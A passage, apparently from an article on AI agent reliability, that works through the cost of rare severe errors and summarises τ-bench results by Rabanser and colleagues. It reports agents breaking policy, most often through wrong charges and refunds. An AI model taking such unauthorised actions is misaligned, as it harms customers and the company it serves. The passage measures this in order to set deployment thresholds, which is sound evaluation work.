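Such an error could matter more to the company than all the others combined. If it costs $5,000 and happens once in 1,000 requests, it adds an average of $5 to every request, compared with a total cost of $1.86 per request in the earlier example with review and $50 mistakes. Even if an agent completed 195 tasks without an error, its true error rate could plausibly be up to about 1.5%, or 1,500 errors in 100,000 requests.

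In τ-bench tests by Rabanser and colleagues, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Severe violations were rare, and the newest models committed fewer violations overall. The researchers multiplied the probability of a violation by its average severity, but they left this measure out of their overall reliability score because an average can make an agent look safe when it behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. They suggest that companies require minimum results for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to regular use.
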